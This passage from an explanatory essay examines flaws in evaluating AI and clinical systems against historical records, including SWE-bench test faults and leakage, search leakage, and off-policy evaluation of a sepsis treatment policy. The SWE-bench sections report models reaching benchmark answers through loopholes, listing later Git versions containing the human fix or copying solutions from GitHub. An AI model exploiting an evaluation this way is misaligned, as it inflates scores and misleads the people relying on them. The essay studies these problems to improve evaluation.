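| Tests check for something the description never mentions | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function named *get_annotation*, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. Another task comes from a single fix for three bugs, and its tests check all three although its description covers only one.

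The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, where faults are more common than in the whole set. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, 82 of 500 would be faulty, or 16 percent. A model that fixed every bug as described, without guessing any hidden requirement, would then score about 84 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, so the benchmark had little room left to show real improvement.

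Tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026) asked project maintainers to review AI-written fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them.

### Fixes the models had already seen

OpenAI first suspected leakage when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the Django project, required a setting called *edit_only* that was not in the task description. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added the setting around version 4.1.

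The company then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns, adapting to their replies. All three could reproduce details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash recited a bug report and its fix when given little more than the task's ID, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them in its questions, so a judge model checked the strongest cases for such leaks.

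These examples prove that the models had seen some of the fixes. They do not show how much of any score came from memory, because OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks each model could recall.

### Later versions of the code

A model could sometimes look up the fix instead of remembering it. Programmers keep a project's history with Git, a tool that stores every saved version of the code. In a 2025 post cited by *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), Jacob Kahn reported that some SWE-bench task environments still contained versions from after the bug report, including the human's fix. A model could list these versions with one ordinary command. An evaluator would create the same problem by cutting a researcher's log just before choice A but leaving the repaired program in the next folder.

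The benchmark's maintainers said only a small fraction of runs had used the loophole, and they removed the later versions. According to *Arctic-SWE* (2026), the environments for SWE-bench Verified are now clean, but those for a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, still contained the fixes. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) measured the effect on scores by testing eight models on 300 tasks in a multilingual version of the benchmark, before and after removing the later code. No model's score rose, and the largest fall was 8 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7.

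Internet access creates the same problem. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model that copied the human's solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them, about two thirds, so an evaluator who treated every copied answer as a failure would have underestimated it.

### Why the faults do not cancel

Unfair tests lower scores and leaked fixes raise them, but the two errors don't reliably cancel out, because they affect different models by different amounts. A leaked fix also helps most on an unfair task, where it supplies the function name or setting that nobody could work out from the description.

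Suppose 82 of the 500 tasks are impossible for a model that hasn't seen the human's fix. Model P can solve 90 percent of the other 418 tasks and has seen none of the fixes. Model Q can solve 80 percent of those 418 and has also memorized the fixes for 40 percent of all 500 tasks, whether or not it could have solved them on its own.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs it can fix unaided | 90% | 80% |
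| Passes on the 418 sound tasks | 376 | 368 |
| Passes on the 82 unfair tasks | 0 | 33 |
| Score on all 500 | 75% | 80% |

For Q the two errors cancel almost exactly, so its score equals its real ability. P's score is 15 points too low, so Q comes out ahead despite being the weaker model. Repairing the tests without stopping the leak would give P 90 percent and Q 88. Stopping the leak without repairing the tests would give them 75 and 67. The evaluator has to do both to get the right scores.

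Scores can also rise over time without any gain in ability if each new model has seen more of the fixes than the last. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified for this reason and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI later withdrew that advice. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, and traces much of the trouble to the source of the tasks. Programmers write bug reports and tests for colleagues who can ask questions, and a test written for one implementation of a change is a poor standard for judging others.

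Dan and colleagues then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. In 403 of these, the main fault made correct answers fail, such as an unstated requirement or a defect in the grading program. In only 56 did the main fault make the task too easy. They gave each rewritten description to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the human's solution, and kept it only if the engineer's program passed the hidden tests. With internet access blocked, Claude Opus 5 passed 99.4 percent of the 642 tasks in the new version.

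### When the model corrects the key

Experts also make mistakes on problems with one exact answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. Each would take a leading specialist about a day or less and has a hard-to-guess answer, usually a number. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right when it could search the web.

At first Astra seemed to have done worse. Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. In every case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

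Errors in the key matter more as models improve. Suppose 5 percent of the key's answers are wrong, the model's mistakes are unrelated to the key's, and the two never give the same wrong answer. If the model is wrong on 20 percent of problems, it disagrees with the key on 24 percent, and it is right in only about one sixth of those disagreements (0.05 × 0.80 = 4 percent of all problems). If the model is wrong on 2 percent, it disagrees with the key on 6.9 percent and is right in 71 percent of those disagreements, so an evaluator who still trusts the key would be wrong in most of them.

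Checking only the disagreements introduces its own bias, since it can raise the model's score but never lower it. If a model and an expert relied on the same faulty formula in a published paper, their answers would agree and nobody would recheck them. This is probably a small problem for calculations, but it would be more serious for yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers always match.

Physicists can settle a disagreement by redoing the calculation, but no such check exists for a choice between A and C. TheoPhysEval does not test research judgment, because the physicists chose the problems. Chandra and colleagues report that, in their experience, AI agents asked for new problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting. They have not measured this, and acknowledge that others may have had different experiences.

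### Testing what a model remembers

Because stated training cutoffs are unreliable, Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff or, more safely, using only events from after the model's release. In their example, a GPT-4o model had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and normally responded that it had no information about a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that November. It gave the correct date when the instructions said that its cutoff was November. The date could have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting.

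For older material, an evaluator can ask questions that a model should not be able to answer without having seen the source. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models a bug report and the project's name but none of its code, and asked which file needed fixing. The best accuracy was 76 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 53 percent on bugs from popular projects outside the benchmark. Accuracy was also lower on newer bugs from the same projects.

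The comparison is necessary because a good programmer can often guess a file's name from the report. But the models may have learned the layout of the benchmark's projects better, which would help with any bug in them, or the outside projects may have had less predictable file names. Either could contribute to the 23-point gap, so the gap does not show that the models had memorised 23 percent of the fixes.

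Recall tests are also better at proving leakage than at ruling it out, because a model that fails to recite a fix may still be biased toward it when writing code.

### Searches and questions that give away the future

A model that can search the web needs search results that don't reflect anything after the decision point. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the city's virology institute appeared prominently, though it became famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. Even if every page was correctly dated, the search engine's ranking reflected which pages people had wanted since then.

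*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) measured how often such searches reveal later events. Google's date filter let through at least one page with important later information for 71 percent of 393 forecasting questions, and a page that gave the answer outright for 41 percent. The forecasts' Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, was 0.24 with clean documents and 0.10 with documents that leaked heavily. Answering 50 percent to every question scores 0.25, so the model showed almost no foresight with clean documents. In the earlier formula for a partly leaked forecast, this improvement corresponds to *w* = 0.35, meaning the leak moved a typical forecast about a third of the way to the truth.

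Deleting pages that mention later events helps only in part, because some get through and because deleting an updated page can also remove a misleading prediction in its earlier version that a real forecaster would have had to deal with. A safer method is to save a collection of documents at a fixed date and let the model search only that. The search program also has to be simple or old enough not to have learned from later events, which may make it worse at finding useful pages.

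Questions can also leak their answers. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10 percent in another, needed no forecasting, because they could only have been in the set if the event had already happened. Another group of researchers had written questions from old news reports, including one about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit, which nobody would think to ask in advance. On yes-or-no questions from this dataset, even weak classifiers were more than 80 percent accurate. Paleka and colleagues propose using a question only if the evaluator could by now have confirmed any of its possible answers.

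SWE-bench gives a similar hint, because every task comes from a report that led to a change in the code. The person who reported the "copy" setting ended by asking whether they had missed something, and a maintainer might well have replied that the program was working as intended. A model taking the test can rule this out. Similarly, if a replay includes only research problems that somebody solved, the model can infer that a solution exists and that people could find it with the tools of the time.

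Unpublished tasks avoid many of these leaks, but not all. Some physicists who contributed to TheoPhysEval had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues cannot exclude leakage. Secrecy also makes errors in the key harder to find. Outsiders could audit SWE-bench Verified because its tasks and tests were public, but that also made it hard for developers to avoid training on them.

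### Models that stop at a chosen year

Some researchers keep later knowledge out of the model itself by training it only on text from before a chosen year. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of these models. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, so that people can test forecasting methods on the past. The Ranke-4B models have cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

Keeping later text out is difficult even when the cutoff is nearly a century ago. *Introducing talkie* describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. According to AI Beat (2026), its answers nevertheless contain some information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the Second World War. Later text may get in through a modern introduction to an old book or a scanned newspaper with the wrong date.

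Developers can look for such leaks by measuring surprise, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the words describing an event. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* quotes a passage from the talkie project in which surprise increases after the cutoff, most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built a test with 2,344 events for a similar purpose. To keep modern ideas out of the later stage of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions, they restricted the example answers to vocabulary from historical documents.

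Training only on old text produces a much weaker model. Luo and colleagues had 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1913, far less than developers use for a leading model. The talkie team also trained a modern twin with the same design and amount of computing, but on text from today's web. The twin did better on knowledge tests, and leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 only about halved the gap. The team suspects that badly scanned text and a different mix of subjects explain much of the rest.

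A period-limited model can therefore cleanly test a method, such as a way of prompting a model to form hypotheses. But it cannot measure the judgment of Claude or GPT-6, because those models were trained on the later literature and nobody can reliably remove that knowledge.

### The Einstein Test

The most ambitious use of such models would be to have one repeat a great discovery. In the proposed Einstein Test, an expert committee chooses a past breakthrough, such as special relativity, assembles the knowledge available before it, and checks that the system has learned nothing else. The system works on the problems that scientists faced at the time. It can request experimental results, which a team of experts supplies if people could have obtained them in that period. To pass, the system has to produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

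The equivalence rule allows different routes to the same theory, which makes the key fairer than one that requires the original argument. Supplying experimental results also lets the system follow some paths the discoverer did not take.

In an early informal attempt, according to the website Mentat, the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a small model on about 22 billion words, mostly from before 1900, and gave it experimental data from the period. Some of its output resembled modern physics, including a statement that light must consist of separate pieces, but it also explained particles in terms of steam engines and rivers. A reader who knows how physics developed will notice the statements that resemble modern physics and may give them too much credit. It would be fairer to count all the model's claims, including the wrong ones, before deciding which were insights.

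*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, takes an approach that needs fewer resources and uses ordinary modern models. It rewrites known discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical terms, so that a model cannot simply recall a familiar name. A capable model might still recognise the puzzle from its structure.

Even if a model's training data contains no trace of a discovery, the people who write the test know what was discovered. The Einstein Test's designers warn that the initial instructions could act as a "guiding hand" by drawing attention to facts that turned out to be crucial. For example, asking a model to explain why light seems to travel at the same speed for every observer already picks out the right puzzle from the many that physicists had in 1905, and much of Einstein's achievement was seeing which assumption to give up.

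Choosing a breakthrough as the test problem also gives the system a hint. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus's orbit differed slightly from what Newton's theory predicted. They proposed an unseen planet and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they proposed another unseen planet, but it does not exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained Mercury's orbit. A test known to be about breakthroughs gives a system a reason to abandon Newton's theory that the astronomers lacked. The committee could remove this advantage by setting both problems without revealing which one needed a new theory.

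## Sepsis treatment and replayed diagnoses: valuing choices that were never made

When a model proposes something that nobody tried, a replay evaluation has no recorded outcome to use. Some medical researchers look for other patients whose doctors did make the proposed choice, while others have a language model invent the missing result.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that has begun to damage the organs. In intensive care, doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Guidelines are general, and the doses doctors choose vary widely.

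Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used past records to build a program that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. They divided 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital into four-hour steps and sorted the steps into 750 patient states according to blood pressure, laboratory results and other measurements. Five dose levels for each treatment gave 25 possible actions. The program then used reinforcement learning, a method that searches for the actions leading to the most reward, to produce a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The reward was 100 if the patient lived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died.

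No patient received the policy's treatment. Komorowski and colleagues used records of 79,073 admissions to other intensive care units, where doctors had made their own decisions, to estimate how well it would have done. They estimated the value of the doctors' treatment at 56.9 and of the AI Clinician's at 84.5. In Imperial College London's announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Wighton wrote that the system "was found to predict the best treatment strategy for patients".

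The estimate implies a large drop in mortality. If a share *m* of patients die, the average reward is 100 − 200*m*, so a value of 84.5 would mean a mortality of about 8 percent, about half the 16.4 percent who actually died in hospital. The implied mortality is probably even lower, because the program counts a reward slightly less the later it comes. Without that discount, the doctors' value would have been about 67 instead of 56.9. Raising the AI Clinician's value in the same proportion gives 99.8, which would mean that almost nobody died. Changing the doses of two treatments seems unlikely to achieve that.

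### Weighting other patients' records

Off-policy evaluation is the general name for estimating how one policy would perform from records that another policy produced. Komorowski and colleagues used a form of it called weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends. It works as follows:

1. At each step of a patient's record, estimate how often doctors gave patients in that state the treatment this patient received.
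2. Find the probability that the new policy would give the same treatment.
3. Divide the policy's probability by the doctors'.
4. Multiply the ratios from all the steps to get the record's weight.
5. Average the patients' outcomes, counting each in proportion to its weight.

If *s* is the patient's state at a step and *a* the treatment the patient received, a record's weight is

w = ∏ P(a | s, new policy) / P(a | s, doctors),

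where the product runs over all the steps. The policy's estimated value is Σ*wR* / Σ*w*, where *R* is each patient's reward and the sums run over all patients.

Suppose doctors give a vasopressor to 20 percent of patients in a given clinical state, and the new policy always gives one. A patient who received it gets a ratio of 1/0.2 = 5, so that patient's record also represents four similar patients who did not. At the next step, doctors give extra fluid half the time and the policy always does. If the patient received the fluid too, that ratio is 2 and the record's weight is 5 × 2 = 10. If the doctors chose differently from the policy at either step, the weight is zero, whatever happened to the patient.

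With enough records and accurate probabilities, this corrects for the difference between what the doctors did and what the policy would do. It needs no model of how the body responds to the drugs.

### How few records remain

Few patient records match a policy through a long series of decisions. If a fixed policy matches the doctors half the time at each of 10 steps, the chance of a complete match is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. Komorowski and colleagues set aside 3,417 of the Boston admissions to choose among 500 versions of their model. At that rate, about three would remain, and a single death among them would raise the estimated mortality from zero to 33 percent.

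Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured the loss for a similar policy they trained on the same Boston database. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had any weight. If five of those 25 had died, the 95 percent interval for the mortality rate would run from about 4 to 36 percent, even with equal weights. A policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment would have kept only 167 patients.

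The patients who remained also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for all patients, because clinicians have fewer chances to depart from the policy during a short stay.

Komorowski and colleagues reduced the problem by evaluating a version of the AI Clinician that follows its own recommendation 99 percent of the time and takes a different action 1 percent of the time, so no record has a weight of exactly zero. But over ten steps, records that match every recommendation would still carry, on average, 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent, of the weight.

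They also restricted the program to treatments that doctors used fairly often. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a later reply to critics, reported that doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5 percent of the time in 513 of the 750 states. The restriction is a sensible safety measure because it keeps the program from recommending something nobody has tried, but it does not ensure that any patient received the whole recommended sequence.

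### Why giving no treatment scored well

The original paper also evaluated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors, for comparison. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noted that this policy outscored the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same result with one of their estimators. For this policy, the weighting keeps only patients who received neither treatment, and doctors leave patients untreated when they are not very ill.

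In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues accepted this explanation but denied that it applied to the AI Clinician. Their program recommended vasopressors 30 percent of the time in the test records, while doctors gave them 17 percent. If the program had gained its high score from untreated patients, it would mostly have recommended no treatment.

The reply addresses that criticism, but patients whose doctors agreed with the program may have been healthier for other reasons. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, a paper on a newer sepsis policy, notes that agreement with doctors is naturally higher in mild cases. A stable patient gets routine care that everyone would recommend, and usually survives.

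Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician is therefore not graded on the hard cases. The doctors' score includes patients who died despite good care, while the program's score gives almost no weight to patients it would have treated differently. Komorowski and colleagues replied that when the two policies differ, little can be concluded about either, whichever was wrong. That is true, but it is also a reason not to treat the gap between the scores of 56.9 and 84.5 as a difference in skill.

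Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the program from the published description and showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours while their version recommended no treatment. This is weaker evidence because, as Komorowski and colleagues objected, one patient's record from a different model does not show how the AI Clinician behaves. The rebuilt version used data from 5,366 patients, all of whom received both treatments, and one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones.

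### Reasons missing from the record

Even unlimited records would not make the estimate reliable if doctors acted on information missing from them. Suppose 200 patients are in the same recorded state, but 100 of them look worse to a doctor at the bedside. Doctors give a vasopressor to 80 of the worse-looking patients and 20 of the others. The drug reduces deaths by a fifth in both groups.

| | Deaths among treated patients | Deaths among untreated patients |
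|---|---|---|
| Look worse | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Look better | 2 of 20 (10%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |
| All | 34 of 100 (34%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Off-policy evaluation can use only the last row. It would estimate mortality at 34 percent if everyone is treated and 20 percent if no one is. The true figures are 25 and 31 percent, so the evaluation would recommend the worse policy. Ten times as many records would narrow the uncertainty around these estimates but would not correct them.

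Adding measures of severity to the patient's state reduces this error. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) warns that without them, never treating anyone might look like a good policy in an evaluation. But nobody can tell from the data alone whether some reason is still missing. Palmer et al. (2019) raised this doubt about the AI Clinician's preference for less fluid. Giving less fluid might save lives, or patients who needed less fluid might have been more likely to live.

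The original paper's other main evidence has the same weakness. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and it rose as doses moved further away in either direction. Gottesman and colleagues found the same U-shaped curve for their own policy, for a policy that chose doses at random, and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so large departures from almost any policy are associated with high mortality. Komorowski and two of the AI Clinician's other developers had co-written this analysis earlier in the year they published the original paper.

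### What has followed

In 2019 Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept, far from ready to recommend doses for patients. Imperial College London then tried the program in "shadow mode", in which off-duty intensive care clinicians reviewed its recommendations on data from recent patients. According to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, the next study was to run the program in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. The study's registry entry, last updated in February 2023, lists a target of 64 participants and an unknown status.

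Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies of medical policies learned from past records. Of these, 45 tested their policies on historical data alone, two used a simulator, and three ran a prospective trial with people.

Frost and colleagues also checked a retrospective evaluation against the truth, which they could do because their patients were simulated. They trained insulin-dosing policies on data from 30 virtual patients with diabetes, then let the policies treat those patients. The retrospective estimates were fairly accurate when the training data kept the original timing of each decision, but 1.5 to 3 times too high when the researchers grouped the data into broad time intervals. With four-hour intervals, every policy did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions it had learned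 from.

Jeter and colleagues objected to the AI Clinician's four-hour steps for a related reason. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can give a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The summary of that step may then show a patient with normal blood pressure who received the drug. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours was coarse and called it a compromise with the available data. The insulin study used a different evaluation method, so its error of 1.5 to 3 times does not apply to sepsis.

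*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) compares a retrospective score with an answer key written by experts. The study evaluated a different sepsis program on 6,928 past patients. Under weighted importance sampling, the program's recommendations scored 2.97 points above the doctors' decisions overall (95 percent interval 1.22 to 4.61). But among patients for whom the reasonable treatments varied widely, the program scored 1.43 points below the doctors. That deficit could be chance, but the drop from the program's performance on other patients was statistically significant. The good overall score is therefore weak evidence of how well the program handles the decisions for which a doctor would most want advice.

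Sivaraman and colleagues then gave six complex cases to 228 critical care physicians. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. Physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1 percent of the time, while always following the program would have been optimal 31.8 percent of the time. The program's figure is about what we would expect if its advice was optimal in two of the six cases, so the comparison depends heavily on which cases the researchers chose.

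Physicians who saw the program's single recommended treatment chose an optimal one 56.3 percent of the time. This was not significantly better than having no advice, but far better than following the advice. When the recommendation was poor, many physicians chose a treatment one dose level away from it, which was often a good choice. Some wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient. A policy that would do worse than doctors on its own may therefore be harmless or even helpful as an adviser, and a score for the policy alone cannot measure that effect.

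*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) treats retrospective scores as an early stage of evidence. They can identify promising treatments and rule out policies that the records cannot support, but showing that a policy improves care requires a study in which people use it.

### Why research logs are harder

Sepsis is a favourable case for off-policy evaluation because doctors make similar decisions thousands of times. The AI Clinician's training data had about 200,000 four-hour steps spread over 750 × 25 = 18,750 combinations of state and action, an average of about ten each. In Anthropic's replay of research sessions, each of the 129 detours was a separate situation in which one researcher made one choice.

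If a model proposes C, rerunning the failed training run on other machines, the evaluator has no record of anyone doing C from the same state, and so has no outcome to weight. The evaluator also does not know how likely the researcher was to choose A, because estimating a probability by counting requires more than one case.

An evaluator could create overlap by grouping decisions, for instance treating every repeated crash as the same state and every hardware test as the same action. But researchers do not choose tests at random, and the log often omits why they suspected the hardware, just as the hospital record omits how a patient looked.

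The way patients are grouped can also determine which treatments a policy recommends. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states with a common clustering program, trained a policy, and repeated this four times from different random starting points. The new policies chose the same treatment as the original only 26 percent of the time. Research situations have no standard set of measurements, so groups of them would probably be even less stable.

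The method could work for small decisions that a laboratory makes very often. Suppose software handles thousands of crashed runs a year and chooses at random whether to restart each one unchanged or with a lower learning rate. The evaluator would know the probability of each choice, and no hidden reason could have influenced it. Each run also involves only one decision, so the weights do not multiply. But a decision that software can make at random thousands of times requires little research judgment. For a rare decision, the evaluator would have to run C or find another way to estimate its result.

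### Inventing the missing test results

Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) lets a system depart from what the original doctors did. Nori, Daswani and colleagues built it from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, 2025). The system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a final diagnosis.

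A language model called the gatekeeper answers the requests. It has the whole published case, including the diagnosis, and is supposed to release only what a doctor could learn from that question or test. If the system orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result that fits the rest of the case and doesn't mark it as invented.

In early trials, the gatekeeper answered "Not Available" when the system requested a test that the original doctors had not ordered. That answer revealed the doctors' choice to the system and discouraged reasonable approaches that differed from theirs. Inventing a result instead keeps that choice hidden.

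A second model scores the final diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. Physicians graded 112 of the same diagnoses and disagreed with the model on five of them. In four of those five, they thought the model had been too strict.

Nori and colleagues also add up the estimated cost of the tests, which measures some of the judgment that a score for the diagnosis alone would miss. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who challenges the leading theory and one who looks for cheaper tests. OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 78.6 percent of cases correctly on its own, at an average cost of $7,850. With MAI-DxO directing it, o3 reached 79.9 percent at about $2,400.

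One case shows where the savings came from. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and gave the wrong diagnosis. MAI-DxO asked whether the patient had drunk any sanitizer, confirmed that he or she had with a blood test, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

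### A gatekeeper that knows the diagnosis

An invented result can be plausible and still give too much away. Suppose a patient has either disease D or disease E, and the two are equally likely on the evidence so far. A test is positive in 70 percent of patients with D and 20 percent of those with E. With real patients, a doctor who follows the test result would be right

0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 75 percent

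of the time. If the gatekeeper always invents the typical result, positive for D and negative for E, the same doctor would be right every time. This is a form of leakage, because the result depends on the diagnosis more closely than a real test would.

The bias could also go the other way. The published case describes a patient who puzzled doctors for some time. If a system orders an unusual test that would have revealed the disease at once, a gatekeeper trying to stay consistent with the case might invent a normal result, and the system would get no credit for its good judgment.

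Nori and colleagues had physicians review 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, some real and some invented, for hints and other inappropriate content. The reviewers flagged eight, and after discussion agreed that none leaked the diagnosis. With no leaks in 508, the true rate is probably below 0.6 percent per response. Physicians taking the test made about 14 requests per case, so even at that rate only about 8 percent of cases would contain a leak.

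This review would not detect an excess of typical results. A positive test is unremarkable in any one patient with D, and the problem shows only when the test is positive in 100 percent of such patients instead of 70. An evaluator could check for this by deleting some real results from the case files, having the gatekeeper invent replacements, and comparing the two sets. The evaluator could also draw the invented results at random, using published rates of how often each test is positive in each disease.

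The physicians used the same gatekeeper as MAI-DxO, so both could benefit from any bias. They would benefit equally only if they relied equally on invented results.

A gatekeeper for the failed training run would have the information that the files were corrupt. If asked for the result of C, it would probably report that the run crashed again at the same place, which is clear evidence that the machines weren't at fault. A real rerun might crash somewhere else, or not at all, and bring the researcher no closer to the cause. The gatekeeper's answer would therefore make C look like a more useful test than it was.

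### The results in Science

Microsoft published new results in *Science* on October 22, 2026. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that MAI-DxO identified the expected diagnosis in 83 percent of the very hard journal cases and 80 percent of a separate set of emergency department cases. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, gives the physicians' scores.

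| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with textbooks and web search | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard journal cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On the emergency cases, which are more typical of hospital work, physicians scored 47 percent.

The comparison depends heavily on the conditions the physicians worked under. In the 2025 study, Nori and colleagues forbade web searches because the published cases are online, and the physicians diagnosed only about 20 percent correctly. In the new results, references raised their score by 14 points, closing almost a quarter of the gap to MAI-DxO. The physicians were also generalists, and 박 cites an objection from the website TechCrunch that hospitals would send such difficult cases to specialists or a team.

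The emergency cases are better evidence about ordinary practice, and MAI-DxO's lead on them is still large, at 33 points instead of 47. Memorization seems unlikely to explain the system's performance, because in the 2025 study the system did about as well on the 56 newest journal cases as on the older ones. Most of those 56 cases appeared after the models' training cutoffs.

None of these scores measures what would happen to patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

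### Cases that always have an answer

Scoring in SDBench depends on every case having a known final diagnosis. Like the cause of a bug, the diagnosis is the same whatever route the system takes. It also limits what the gatekeeper can invent, because invented results have to be consistent with it. For an open research question, a gatekeeper would have no established answer to work from, so any results it invented would be guesses about what the researcher wanted to find out.

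But in this benchmark, as in a replay built only from solved problems, the system can assume that there is an answer to find. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of their patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so they could not measure false positives, or diagnoses of diseases the patient doesn't have.

False positives could matter more than the score in everyday use. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients with a given complaint have a rare disease. A system that recognises it 83 percent of the time would find about 8 of them. If it also wrongly diagnosed the disease in 5 percent of the other 990, it would produce about 50 false alarms, and only about one in seven of its positive diagnoses would be right. The same system could still score 83 percent on a benchmark in which every patient is seriously ill.

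Many strange results in research are due to chance, and these are the equivalent of healthy patients. A researcher with good judgment repeats the measurement once and moves on. A test made only from real bugs and discoveries would favour a system that investigates every oddity at length. To measure whether a system stops investigating when it should, an evaluator would have to include some cases with nothing to find.

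## Running the alternatives and recording decisions in advance

Researchers who work on computers can often go back and try the option they didn't choose, which a doctor choosing a dose for a sepsis patient can't do. They can because the state of a training run is a set of files. An evaluator who has saved the model's parameters, the data and the code can copy them and restart from the same point as often as the budget allows.

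In the training example, the evaluator could make three copies of the state just before the researcher's choice. The evaluator would lower the learning rate in one copy (A), remove the corrupted files from another (B), and rerun the last stretch on different machines in the third (C). This gives Y(A), Y(B) and Y(C) from the same state *s*. The evaluator no longer has to assume that B would have worked as well on the first day as it did after A, or to estimate the result of C statistically from other people's decisions.

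Someone still has to continue the work after C. The comparison is fair only if equally capable people, or the same model, continue all three copies with the same time and money.

### Carrying out human and AI ideas

People can also carry out whole research ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea written by an expert or a language model. The ideas came from an earlier study in which reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

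Ratings of the AI ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas finished ahead on several measures. This is a serious problem for tests such as TASTE, because reviewers who read only a proposal may miss weaknesses that become obvious when someone tries the idea.

Researchers were assigned to ideas at random, so neither group of ideas systematically got the better researchers. But only one person carried out each idea, so the result for any single idea could still depend on that person's skill. The study is also hard to repeat on a larger scale, since 43 projects at about 100 hours each add up to roughly two years of full-time work.

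### Five cheap experiments from one paper

*RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) used smaller experiments and had models do the work. It started from seven papers on language processing that became public in August and September 2026, so few follow-ups existed for a model to find and copy.

1. A model read a paper and its code and proposed five "minimum viable experiments", which are cheap tests of whether a direction deserves more investment. Each of six models did this once alone and once as a team of separate instances.
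2. For each experiment, the model set a threshold for the result, estimated the probability of passing it, and ranked the five from most to least worth pursuing.
3. Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol carried out every experiment, including those ranked last, without seeing the forecasts or rankings. Each had at most 45 minutes on one machine.
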